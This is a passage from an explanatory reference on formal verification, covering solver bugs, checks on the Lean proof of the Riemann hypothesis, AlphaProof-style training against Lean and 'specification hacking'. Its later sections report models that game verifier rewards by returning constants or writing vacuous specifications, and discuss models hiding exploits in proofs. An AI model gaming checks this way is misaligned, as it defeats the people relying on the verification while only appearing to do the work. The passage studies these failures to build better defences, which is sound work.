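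The bug involved sums such as v + 2w. If v and w are bits (0 or 1), the sum is at most 3. cvc5 applied this rule before checking that v and w were bits. It therefore returned "unsat" for the equation v + 2w = 4, although v = 0 and w = 2 is a solution. A verifier that relied on this answer could have declared a flawed program safe. The fix, merged on 27 February 2026, moved six lines of code.

A proof assistant's kernel can be small because it checks a finished proof, whereas a solver has to find the answer. The solver combines fast, complicated procedures for whole numbers, arrays, bits and other kinds of data, and any of them can lead it to return "unsat", meaning that no solution exists. Unless there is further evidence for that result, all of that code is part of the trusted base.

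A proof certificate can supply the evidence. The solver records the steps that led to "unsat", and a much simpler program checks them. Suppose the constraints are x + y ≥ 5, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2. The certificate only has to show that adding the last two gives x + y ≤ 4, which contradicts the first. Finding the right combination among thousands of constraints may be hard, but checking it takes only addition.

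In the cvc5 example, a certificate would have had to justify the claim that v and w are bits. Nothing in the equation supports that claim, so a careful checker would have rejected the step. But certificates can be very large, and solvers can't produce them for every kind of reasoning. They also cover only the solver's work, so checking one wouldn't catch a mistake in translating the program into formulas.

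### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that its zeros are all either negative even numbers or complex numbers with real part ½. Alpöge released the proof of this conjecture on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release contained only a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper to review.

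Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which lists questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. On 21 November, the developers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the Riemann proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) details many of the checks. The table shows what each check was meant to rule out.

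| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's version |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves something else | comparator and a second tool matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| The proof adds an assumption | The axiom list contains only the three standard axioms |
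| Someone changed Mathlib's definitions | All 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones |
| Code in the proof interferes with the checker | Checkers read an exported data file that can't run anything |
| A checker has a bug | Several independent checkers accepted the proof |

The exported proof is about 62 GB. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean's official kernel, which can use only one thread, was still running when Sutherland last updated the results on the evening of 20 November, but it had accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement.

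Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, unlike the July checkers. This result assumes standard set theory. It covers the rules of Lean's logic as well as the checker's code, so it also addresses the worry that the logic might be inconsistent. Con-leche could not have accepted Gopinathan's proof of `False`, whatever trick produced it.

Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, began working toward con-leche two days after the Collatz fix. Mario Carneiro had been trying for years to verify lean4lean, but the theory wasn't finished. Breitner first had Claude build a checker that would justify each step in set theory. It handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. While building it, Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds nested types from simpler ones and proves that the rebuilt types behave correctly. This dealt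 with the part of the logic that had caused the July bug. Con-leche came later and checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

The guarantee covers only false acceptances. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy it, just as a program that always returns "false" satisfied one of CLEVER's specifications. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of tests for Lean checkers, con-leche gave no verdict on 6 of 150 valid proofs. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron also gave no verdict on the Riemann proof because it used a type they didn't support. Giving no verdict on a valid proof is safer than accepting a false one, since another checker can still accept the valid proof.

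Con-leche is a Lean program, so it still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where one of the September bugs was. Con-ron is written in Rust, which reduces that dependence. The Arena now lists 36 checkers, in languages that include COBOL and Fortran, but nine of them accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the tests.

### What a reader still has to inspect

No checker can tell whether the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. People have to read the statement. This version is equivalent to Mathlib's but puts the conditions in a different order:

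```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta` and the definitions it uses. These are part of Mathlib, and other mathematicians have examined them and proved theorems about them.

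Nobody needs to read the 17 million lines of proof, because a sound checker rejects any wrong step. Alpöge's code also adds its own definitions, but a bad one can't change what the final theorem means, because the theorem's statement doesn't use any of them.

Even this short statement has a history of mistakes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. The statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers, because the zeta function is zero at −2. The less obvious exception is for 1, where the zeta function has no value. A Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib's version returns about −0.977 there.

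The first version of the formal statement lacked that exception. Loeffler and Stoll, who wrote the definitions, explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that this could have been a serious error. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Since the value isn't 0, the two versions are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Those statements came with the proof instead of from Mathlib, so fewer people had studied them. They apply only where the real part of s is greater than 0 and less than 1. With "at least 0" instead, they would have been false, because some L-functions have zeros where the real part is exactly 0. A reader has about 24 lines to inspect, including these statements and the list of axioms.

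On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Sutherland checked it too and noticed that, although its statements have the same wording as the originals, it uses a different version of Mathlib, in which some of the underlying definitions have changed. The changes are probably harmless, but Sutherland hadn't formally proved that the two sets of statements are equivalent.

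### Fermat's Last Theorem and longer statements

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 work-years to write 500,000 lines of proof for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that its theorem matches Mathlib's statement.

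The Riemann result depends on these checks more than the Fermat result does. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 1995, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Claude followed a simplified version of it. The theorem would still be true even if Claude had cheated. Nobody had an independent proof of the Riemann hypothesis when the Riemann proof appeared, so confidence in the result came almost entirely from the Lean code.

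Even Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to misstate. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean definition in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the definition but not a proof of it, so the failed proof would expose the mistake, whereas a statement that is too weak could be proved without anyone noticing the error.

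Many theorems are much harder to state. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This evidence is limited, because a mistake could have made the theorem easier to prove.

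Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state its main theorem. Buzzard found this for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question about algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have thought it did.

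### Why most software has no such statement

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually good case for formal proof. Number theorists have worked with it for more than 160 years, so they would probably notice if a formal version had a different meaning. It also takes only one line to state using Mathlib's definitions.

A software specification is usually new, and few people have read it. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Specifications also change as people add features, so people have to keep checking them. A program may have to be fast and keep secrets, requirements that don't apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

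A theorem also doesn't have to run, so a checked proof in pure mathematics depends on only two of the four premises behind "this code is verified", the ones about the statement and the checker. The premises about the running code and its environment don't apply.

Some software comes closer. Sorting has a short specification that everyone agrees on, and SymCrypt's specification of ML-KEM follows a public standard. But a theorem about ML-KEM decapsulation covers only one function of a much larger system, and somebody still has to check that the rest of the system uses that function correctly.

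### Will a false proof fool experts for two days?

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256, payable to charity, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must claim an important result and pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it must need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

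That person has a background in cybersecurity and formal methods. The argument is that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proofs, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Security experts have also learned not to rule out strange attacks. In Rowhammer, for example, a program repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip until bits change in another part. A similar attack could corrupt a proof checker, and models can hide a small exploit in millions of lines of code.

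The other bettor, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees that there will probably be more soundness bugs and that some models will exploit them. The two disagree about how long the cheating would remain hidden. Experts can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel is likely to look odd when the proof is inspected another way. In the Collatz case, Lean reported an error when the faulty declaration was written back out as ordinary source code. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing also has to call certain functions, which a simple text search can often find.

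Kumar's disproof is weak evidence that a false proof could fool experts, since even the bettor who expects this to happen concedes that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could spot the cheating. The Riemann proof showed that the community can run many checks within a day, but it was correct, so it didn't test how quickly people would find a hidden flaw. Since the bet began, verified checkers have made it much harder to get away with a kernel exploit. A wrong definition now seems more likely to fool experts, especially in a theorem whose statement depends on thousands of lines that nobody has read carefully. The bettor who trusts the experts admits having given that possibility less attention.

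## AlphaProof and its successors: reinforcement learning against Lean

Because Lean checks proofs automatically, a model can practise on millions of problems without anyone marking its work. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned this way and reached the standard of a silver medallist at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most of its exercises were English problems translated into Lean by machine, and many of the translations were wrong. This did little harm, because the model could still learn by proving or refuting a mistranslated statement. Other developers then trained language models against Lean with simpler methods. By late 2026, general-purpose models were beating most of these specialised provers.

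### Proving as a game for one player

AlphaProof's design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes theorem proving as a similar game. The position is Lean's proof state, meaning the current assumptions and the remaining goals, and each move is a tactic. The proof about linear search at the start of this reference took two moves, `intro` and `exact`. Lean carries out each move or rejects it, and checks whether the proof is complete.

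The system receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. A split into two parts of four tactics each scores −4, while one into parts of two and six scores −6, although both need eight tactics. This encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search uses these outputs to decide what to try. At each position, it picks the tactic with the highest value of

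0.99^(T − 1) + c · p · √N / (n + 1)

Here T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish, including this one, and p reflects how highly the network rates the tactic. N counts all the tries from this position, n counts the tries of this tactic, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term is 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof, 0.96 if five are needed and 0.61 if fifty are. The second term shrinks as the search keeps trying the same tactic, so the search tries others too. When a goal has split into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

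### Eighty million exercises, many of them mistranslated

Training a prover requires many different theorems, whereas a chess program can learn from games that all start from the same position. People had written far too few theorems in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from English. The model produced multiple Lean versions of each problem, about 80 million statements in all.

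AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. The system then worked through the translated problems. On each attempt, it was assigned at random to prove or disprove the statement. Successful proofs and disproofs became training data, and failed attempts were discarded.

Suppose the English problem says that subtracting b from a and then adding b gives a again. A translator might choose natural numbers for a and b. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and the translated statement is false. A short proof refutes it:

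```
theorem refuted : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 2 3) (by decide)
```

The proof assumes the statement, applies it to 2 and 3, and gets 3 = 2, which is false. This reasoning is valid and gives the model practice in finding counterexamples, but it has no bearing on the original problem. If the mistranslation had produced a true statement instead, a proof of it would have been equally valid.

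The final translation process got only 60% of 50 representative IMO problems right on its first try, so restricting training to faithful translations would have required people to check millions of statements.

A sound problem can still be useless, for example if its assumptions contradict each other, so that one line proves it. AlphaProof therefore chose problems by difficulty, giving priority to new ones and to those it solved on some attempts but not others. It rarely returned to a problem it had proved twelve times in a row, and never to one it had disproved.

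DeepMind's software turned a goal into its negation using a special axiom that would make Lean inconsistent if proofs could use it freely. To guard against false proofs, a final check confirmed that every finished proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

### The 2024 Olympiad

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning, which means that it continued training after it had seen the problem. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of a single theorem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the original theorem.

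The method is effective but needs a lot of compute. On 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one TPU, Google's AI chip, and 43.7% with twelve hours. With test-time training, it solved 53.9% using 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% using 500. These compute figures exclude about 80,000 TPU-days for the main training and 100,000 for translating the exercises.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, whereas contestants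 have nine hours for all six.

Here a mistranslation would have mattered, because the judges wanted solutions to the actual problems. Experts therefore wrote the Lean statements by hand.

AlphaProof's practice in refuting statements also helped with IMO problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini suggested 500 possible answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

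### Sample, check, train, repeat

Many language-model provers write a whole proof as text, without tree search. The simplest way to train one is expert iteration. The model writes many proofs, Lean checks them, and the developers train the model on the ones that pass. The improved model then tries the problems that are still unsolved. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used expert iteration for the first stage of training.

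A later stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also learns from failures. The model attempts several proofs of the same theorem, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

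If a group of four has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

- The successful proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73.
- Each failed proof has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the failure −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one.

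If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

This is the usual outcome for hard theorems. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, all four attempts in a group of four will fail 96% of the time. Ren and colleagues used groups of 32, in which every attempt would still fail 72% of the time.

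### Smaller steps and error messages

One remedy is to split a theorem into lemmas. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 wrote outlines like the following one, in which each `have` states a lemma and leaves its proof as `sorry`:

```
theorem product_le (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y = 2) : x * y ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - y)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2 = 4 * (x * y) := by sorry
  have h3 : 4 * (x * y) ≤ 4 := by sorry
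  linarith
```

A smaller model then tried to prove each lemma separately. If it had an independent 20% chance of proving each of the three, it would prove them all in one attempt only 0.8% of the time. Four attempts at the whole theorem would then all fail 97% of the time, compared with 41% for four attempts at a single lemma. Ren and colleagues assembled the finished lemmas into hundreds of complete proofs that the smaller model couldn't have written in one attempt, and used them to prepare the large model for reinforcement learning. They also used the lemmas as separate exercises.

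Another remedy is to let the model correct its mistakes during an attempt. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model that submits one lemma at a time, reads Lean's response and keeps the lemmas that pass. It can also search Lean's mathematical library and run Python, making up to 28 such calls per attempt. An early error no longer ruins the attempt, so more groups should contain a success.

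ByteDance also removed exercises that the model already solved easily or never solved. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on the remaining exercises rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10. But removing the hardest exercises prevents the model from learning from them. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) suggests adding lemmas or part of a proof to the prompt for such problems, so that some attempts succeed.

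Lean cannot check whether an outline is useful. It accepts an outline whose only lemma repeats the theorem, or one with a false lemma that implies the theorem. ByteDance therefore used language models as well as Lean to check the outlines written by its separate outline-writing model. The reward was positive only if the outline had at least three lemmas, none of them was judged false, and the outline scored high enough for quality.

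### From 49 Putnam problems to 670

The clearest record of progress is PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a difficult competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The last two systems in the table use general-purpose models. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop, developed at Meta, that gives a model access to Lean and keeps it working until a proof passes or the money runs out. EUREKA is the agent that proved nearly all of VERINA.

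| System | Published | Model | PutnamBench problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | trained for Lean | 49 of 658 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | trained for Lean | 331 of 660 |
| AlphaProof | November 2025 | trained for Lean | 56% of 189 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | trained for Lean | 88% of 660 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | general-purpose | 670 of 672 |
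| EUREKA | November 2026 | general-purpose | 670 of 672 |

The scores depend on how a system searches for proofs as well as on training. The main model in Seed-Prover 1.5 alone proved 359 problems (54%). The full system reached 88% by writing a proof in ordinary language, turning it into an outline and repeatedly splitting any part it couldn't prove into smaller ones.

Provers also moved beyond competitions. According to *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's prover found four false exercises in a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, gave a counterexample to each, and proved all the other exercises it tried. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026) reported that AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, had settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It had also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online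 encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean settled the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

### How far general-purpose models have overtaken specialised provers

Specialised provers have lost their lead on competition problems. In h1, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six 2026 IMO problems for about $8 each. EUREKA cost 17 cents per problem on PutnamBench, including failed attempts.

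General-purpose models are also ahead on harder problems. On 100 algebra problems at or above PhD qualifying exam level, h1 solved 43 with the inexpensive open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash and 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral trained for Lean, had solved 34. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 50, with a spending limit of less than 30 cents per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

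These results don't show that training against Lean was a dead end. The newer models are much larger than AlphaProof's network, and their developers may have trained them on Lean proofs too. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that most frontier models are black boxes and that they can't measure how much the models benefited from exposure to the benchmarks.

The software around the model also matters. On 100 Putnam problems, h1 solved 69 and an earlier simple loop solved 18, both using Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. The earlier loop made the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets it edit a few lines at a time.

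More elaborate systems still do better sometimes. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which can call AlphaProof, solved an Erdős problem on which all sixteen of h1's attempts timed out in Lean. But on five other Erdős problems, h1 had a higher success rate with the same language model, at a lower average cost per success.

Single theorems are also easier than whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents an agent system that formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle had failed on both papers after tens of hours.

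### What Lean's verdict does not teach

Training only on Lean's verdict does not reward clear writing. One of the sample AlphaProof proofs that Hubert and colleagues published shows that an integral equals 3π/8. It includes a separate case for there being no real numbers and names a variable `and`, but Lean accepts it. The reward of −1 per tactic favours proofs with few steps, even if each step is a dense line of code.

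People can repair this afterwards. Aristotle found the first proofs of the results in *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026) and verified them in Lean. One of the paper's authors then studied the arguments, asked Aristotle to clarify them, and wrote new proofs for publication. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October, it promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve the citations, exposition and presentation of future ones. Lean can't help much with those, but it does catch ordinary mistakes. According to Xena, a sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code.

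A model also can't learn from Lean's verdict which theorems are worth proving. AlphaProof's training software ranked problems by "interestingness", which depended only on whether the system had tried a problem and how often it had succeeded. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste as an open research question.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the English problem, so training a faithful translator requires another source of feedback. DeepMind trained its translator on about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. Lean could help with further training only on problems that already had an expert version. The translator made new attempts at these problems, and the developers kept the attempts that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the expert version.

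A prover can still expose some bad translations by refuting them. h1 refuted a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because that version was missing an assumption. As with CLEVER's references, mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the hardest to catch this way.

### Transfer to software proofs

It is unclear how much training on mathematics helps with proofs about programs. Competition problems mostly use concepts that Lean's library already contains, whereas a program usually brings its own definitions. EUREKA's results on StochBench, a set of graduate problems about random processes, suggest that this difference matters. Ganguly and colleagues report that EUREKA proved 97% of the theorems stated with existing definitions, but only 72% of those that had to assume properties of objects the library doesn't define.

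Earlier models did badly on software. Ganguly and colleagues cite two 2026 evaluations of general-purpose models and specialised provers in which the best scores were 24.3% on VERINA and 3.0% on NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof obligations about programs. Goedel-Code-Prover, which its developers trained specifically for proofs about code, reached 68.8% on VERINA, which suggests that training on such proofs helps.

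EUREKA then did much better with no such training, proving 585 of the 600 obligations in NTP4VC and refuting nine others. DeepMind has moved from mathematics to software with AlphaProof Code, the system behind the Signal proofs. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of mathematical training, because the systems differ in their models, tools and budgets. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on mathematical proofs, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same programs to verify.

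## Training on a program verifier's verdict: how models exploited weak specifications

Mistranslated problems did AlphaProof little harm, because proving the wrong theorem is still practice in proving. Weak specifications can do more harm to a model that is learning to write verified programs. If a useless program satisfies a weak specification, the verifier accepts it, the model receives the reward, and training makes such programs more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) calls this specification hacking.

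This happened in Tan's own experiments and, in a different form, to a team that trained models to write specifications. In October 2026, a third team presented a reward that stopped models from tampering with specifications, though it can't measure whether the original specification was any good.

### Full reward for returning zero

For a master's thesis at MIT, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 618 exercises from the vericoding benchmark. Each had an English description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. The model wrote eight programs per exercise, and a variant of GRPO trained it to make higher-scoring programs more likely. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, but 0 if it changed the specification or used a known way around the verifier, such as `assume false`.

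On 265 other exercises, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The thesis gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they aren't success rates, because programs that compiled but failed verification also earned a small reward. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed verification.

Tan then read the programs for five exercises that the software had logged. They had become very short, and they hardly changed as training went on. This is the one for an exercise called Cowbell Packing, together with its specification and with some names changed:

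```
method Pack(n: int, k: int, bells: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, bells)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny was right to accept the program, because it had to prove that 0 is at least 0, which is true for every input. The fault is in the postcondition, which doesn't mention packing. Tan's safeguards against cheating couldn't help because the model hadn't changed the specification.

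In another exercise, about the area of a farm, the postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The file defined that function as ab − a − b + 1, and the model just called it. Dafny was again right to accept the program, and here the program also gives the correct answer if the formula is correct. But the reward doesn't measure whether the model could have worked out the formula.

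Models tend to find such shortcuts early in training. With GRPO, a model learns from a group of eight attempts only if their rewards differ. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of writing and proving the intended algorithm, but a 20% chance of writing a program that just returns a constant. Rewards would differ in about 8% of groups if the specification is sound, but in about 83% if it accepts the constant, so the model would learn much faster from the faulty exercise.

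Five exercises are too few to show how much of the rise came from shortcuts. To get cleaner data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the English, and how much of the solution it gave away. About half of the tasks, 1,149, passed. The same small model's average reward on these tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. This suggests that shortcuts contributed a lot to the earlier result, although the filter also removed tasks that were merely easy.

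Tan next trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which could make up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. Its success rate on the held-out tasks rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% was the small model's final reward, so the comparison mixes two models and two measures. Tan acknowledges that too many things changed at once to attribute the improvement to the extra attempts. They seem to have mattered little, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged validation episodes came on the first attempt. In the training logs, more than half of the episodes that began with a failure later produced empty or nearly empty programs.

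### When the model writes the specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reversed the task by giving a model a finished Dafny program and having it add the specification and loop invariants. At first, they rewarded the model when its specification compiled and Dafny could prove that the program met it.

The easiest way to earn that reward is to promise nothing. The trained models left out clauses that were hard to prove and added ones like these:

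```
ensures 500 <= 5000
ensures "abc" == "abc"
```

The guarantee that 500 is at most 5,000 holds for any program, so the verdict was correct here too. But callers learn nothing from that guarantee, and Dafny lets them rely only on the specification.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Dafny checks two implications:

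1. If an input meets the reference's preconditions, it also meets the model's preconditions.
2. For such an input, any output that meets the model's postconditions also meets the reference's postconditions.

Suppose the reference is the full specification of linear search and the model leaves out the third postcondition, that no earlier element equals x. For the array 4, 7, 7, 9 and x = 7, returning 2 meets the model's specification but not the reference, so the second implication fails and the model doesn't get the extra reward.

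The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models as percentages of 512 test programs. All the models were first trained on 3,000 examples.

| Model size | Reinforcement learning | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | none | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 billion | verdict only | 92.8 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 billion | verdict and comparison | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 14 billion | none | 62.9 | 34.2 |
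| 14 billion | verdict only | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| 14 billion | verdict and comparison | 85.9 | 55.3 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the verifier's verdict matched the 14-billion-parameter model in verification rate. But only about a fifth of its specifications were as strong as the reference, hardly more than before reinforcement learning. Training on a comparison with the reference specifications lowered both models' verification rates but produced many more useful specifications.

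A specification judged stronger than the reference can still allow wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks for the letter p in a grid. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains a p and guarantees that the returned position holds one. A model trained with the comparison wrote a specification that also covers grids without a p, for which the program returns (−1, −1). Yan and colleagues call this specification strictly stronger, but as printed it is not, because its postconditions apply only when both coordinates are −1 or when neither is. It therefore allows the answer (−1, 3) for a grid that contains a p, which the reference rules out.

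The comparison also needs a reference, and a weak reference lets weak specifications pass. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference. It runs the program on sample inputs, changes the outputs to wrong ones, and rewards a verified specification for the share of these wrong input-output pairs that the specification rejects. In its example, a program returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. A specification that assumes a non-empty array and guarantees only that no element exceeds the result rejects just the 3, so it scores 0.25. If the specification instead allows empty arrays and also requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of its elements, it rejects all but the 99 and scores 0.75.

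This method treats the program as the standard of correctness, so if the program has a bug, the highest-scoring specification is the one that describes the bug most precisely.

A model trained to write specifications from English tasks can also hide the solution inside the specification, much as the farm exercise did. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a judge that looks for this. A specification that states the condition a correct answer must meet can earn the full reward of 1. The reward is 0.4 if the specification builds a list of candidate answers, such as all sublists of the input, and applies the condition to them. The judge also flags specifications that replace the condition with an algorithm for the answer.

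### Scoring the parts of a proof

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the specification fixed and changed how they scored the model's work. They used two tasks. In code generation, the model receives a specification and writes the program and its proof annotations, such as loop invariants. In annotation repair, it also receives a correct program and writes only the annotations. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors and submit, and is scored on its best submission.

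A pass/fail verdict gives no credit for a mostly correct proof. Ma and colleagues instead score a submission by the proof obligations it discharges, weighted by category. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks (such as array bounds) 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each. In annotation repair, loop invariants have the highest weight.

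Before the model starts, the software runs the verifier on the task and counts the unproved obligations, N, in each category. If a submission leaves e obligations unproved in a category, its share for that category is (N − e)/N, or 0 if e is larger than N. The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories in the task. Suppose a task starts with four unproved postconditions (weight 1) and two unproved preconditions (weight 0.5), and a submission proves all but one postcondition. Then Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83.

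Counting in advance excludes the model's own annotations. If they counted, the model could add the loop invariant `true` many times and get credit for proving it each time.

Annotation repair also uses hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model never sees. For linear search, one could be the invariant that no element before position i equals x. The software inserts the probe into the submission as a separate assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. If the probe were inserted as another invariant, it would help to prove itself, because the verifier assumes a loop's invariants hold at the start of a pass when checking that the pass preserves them. The software drops any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. This leaves most of the DafnyBench repair tasks with no probes, so the probes matter mainly for the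 harder tasks.

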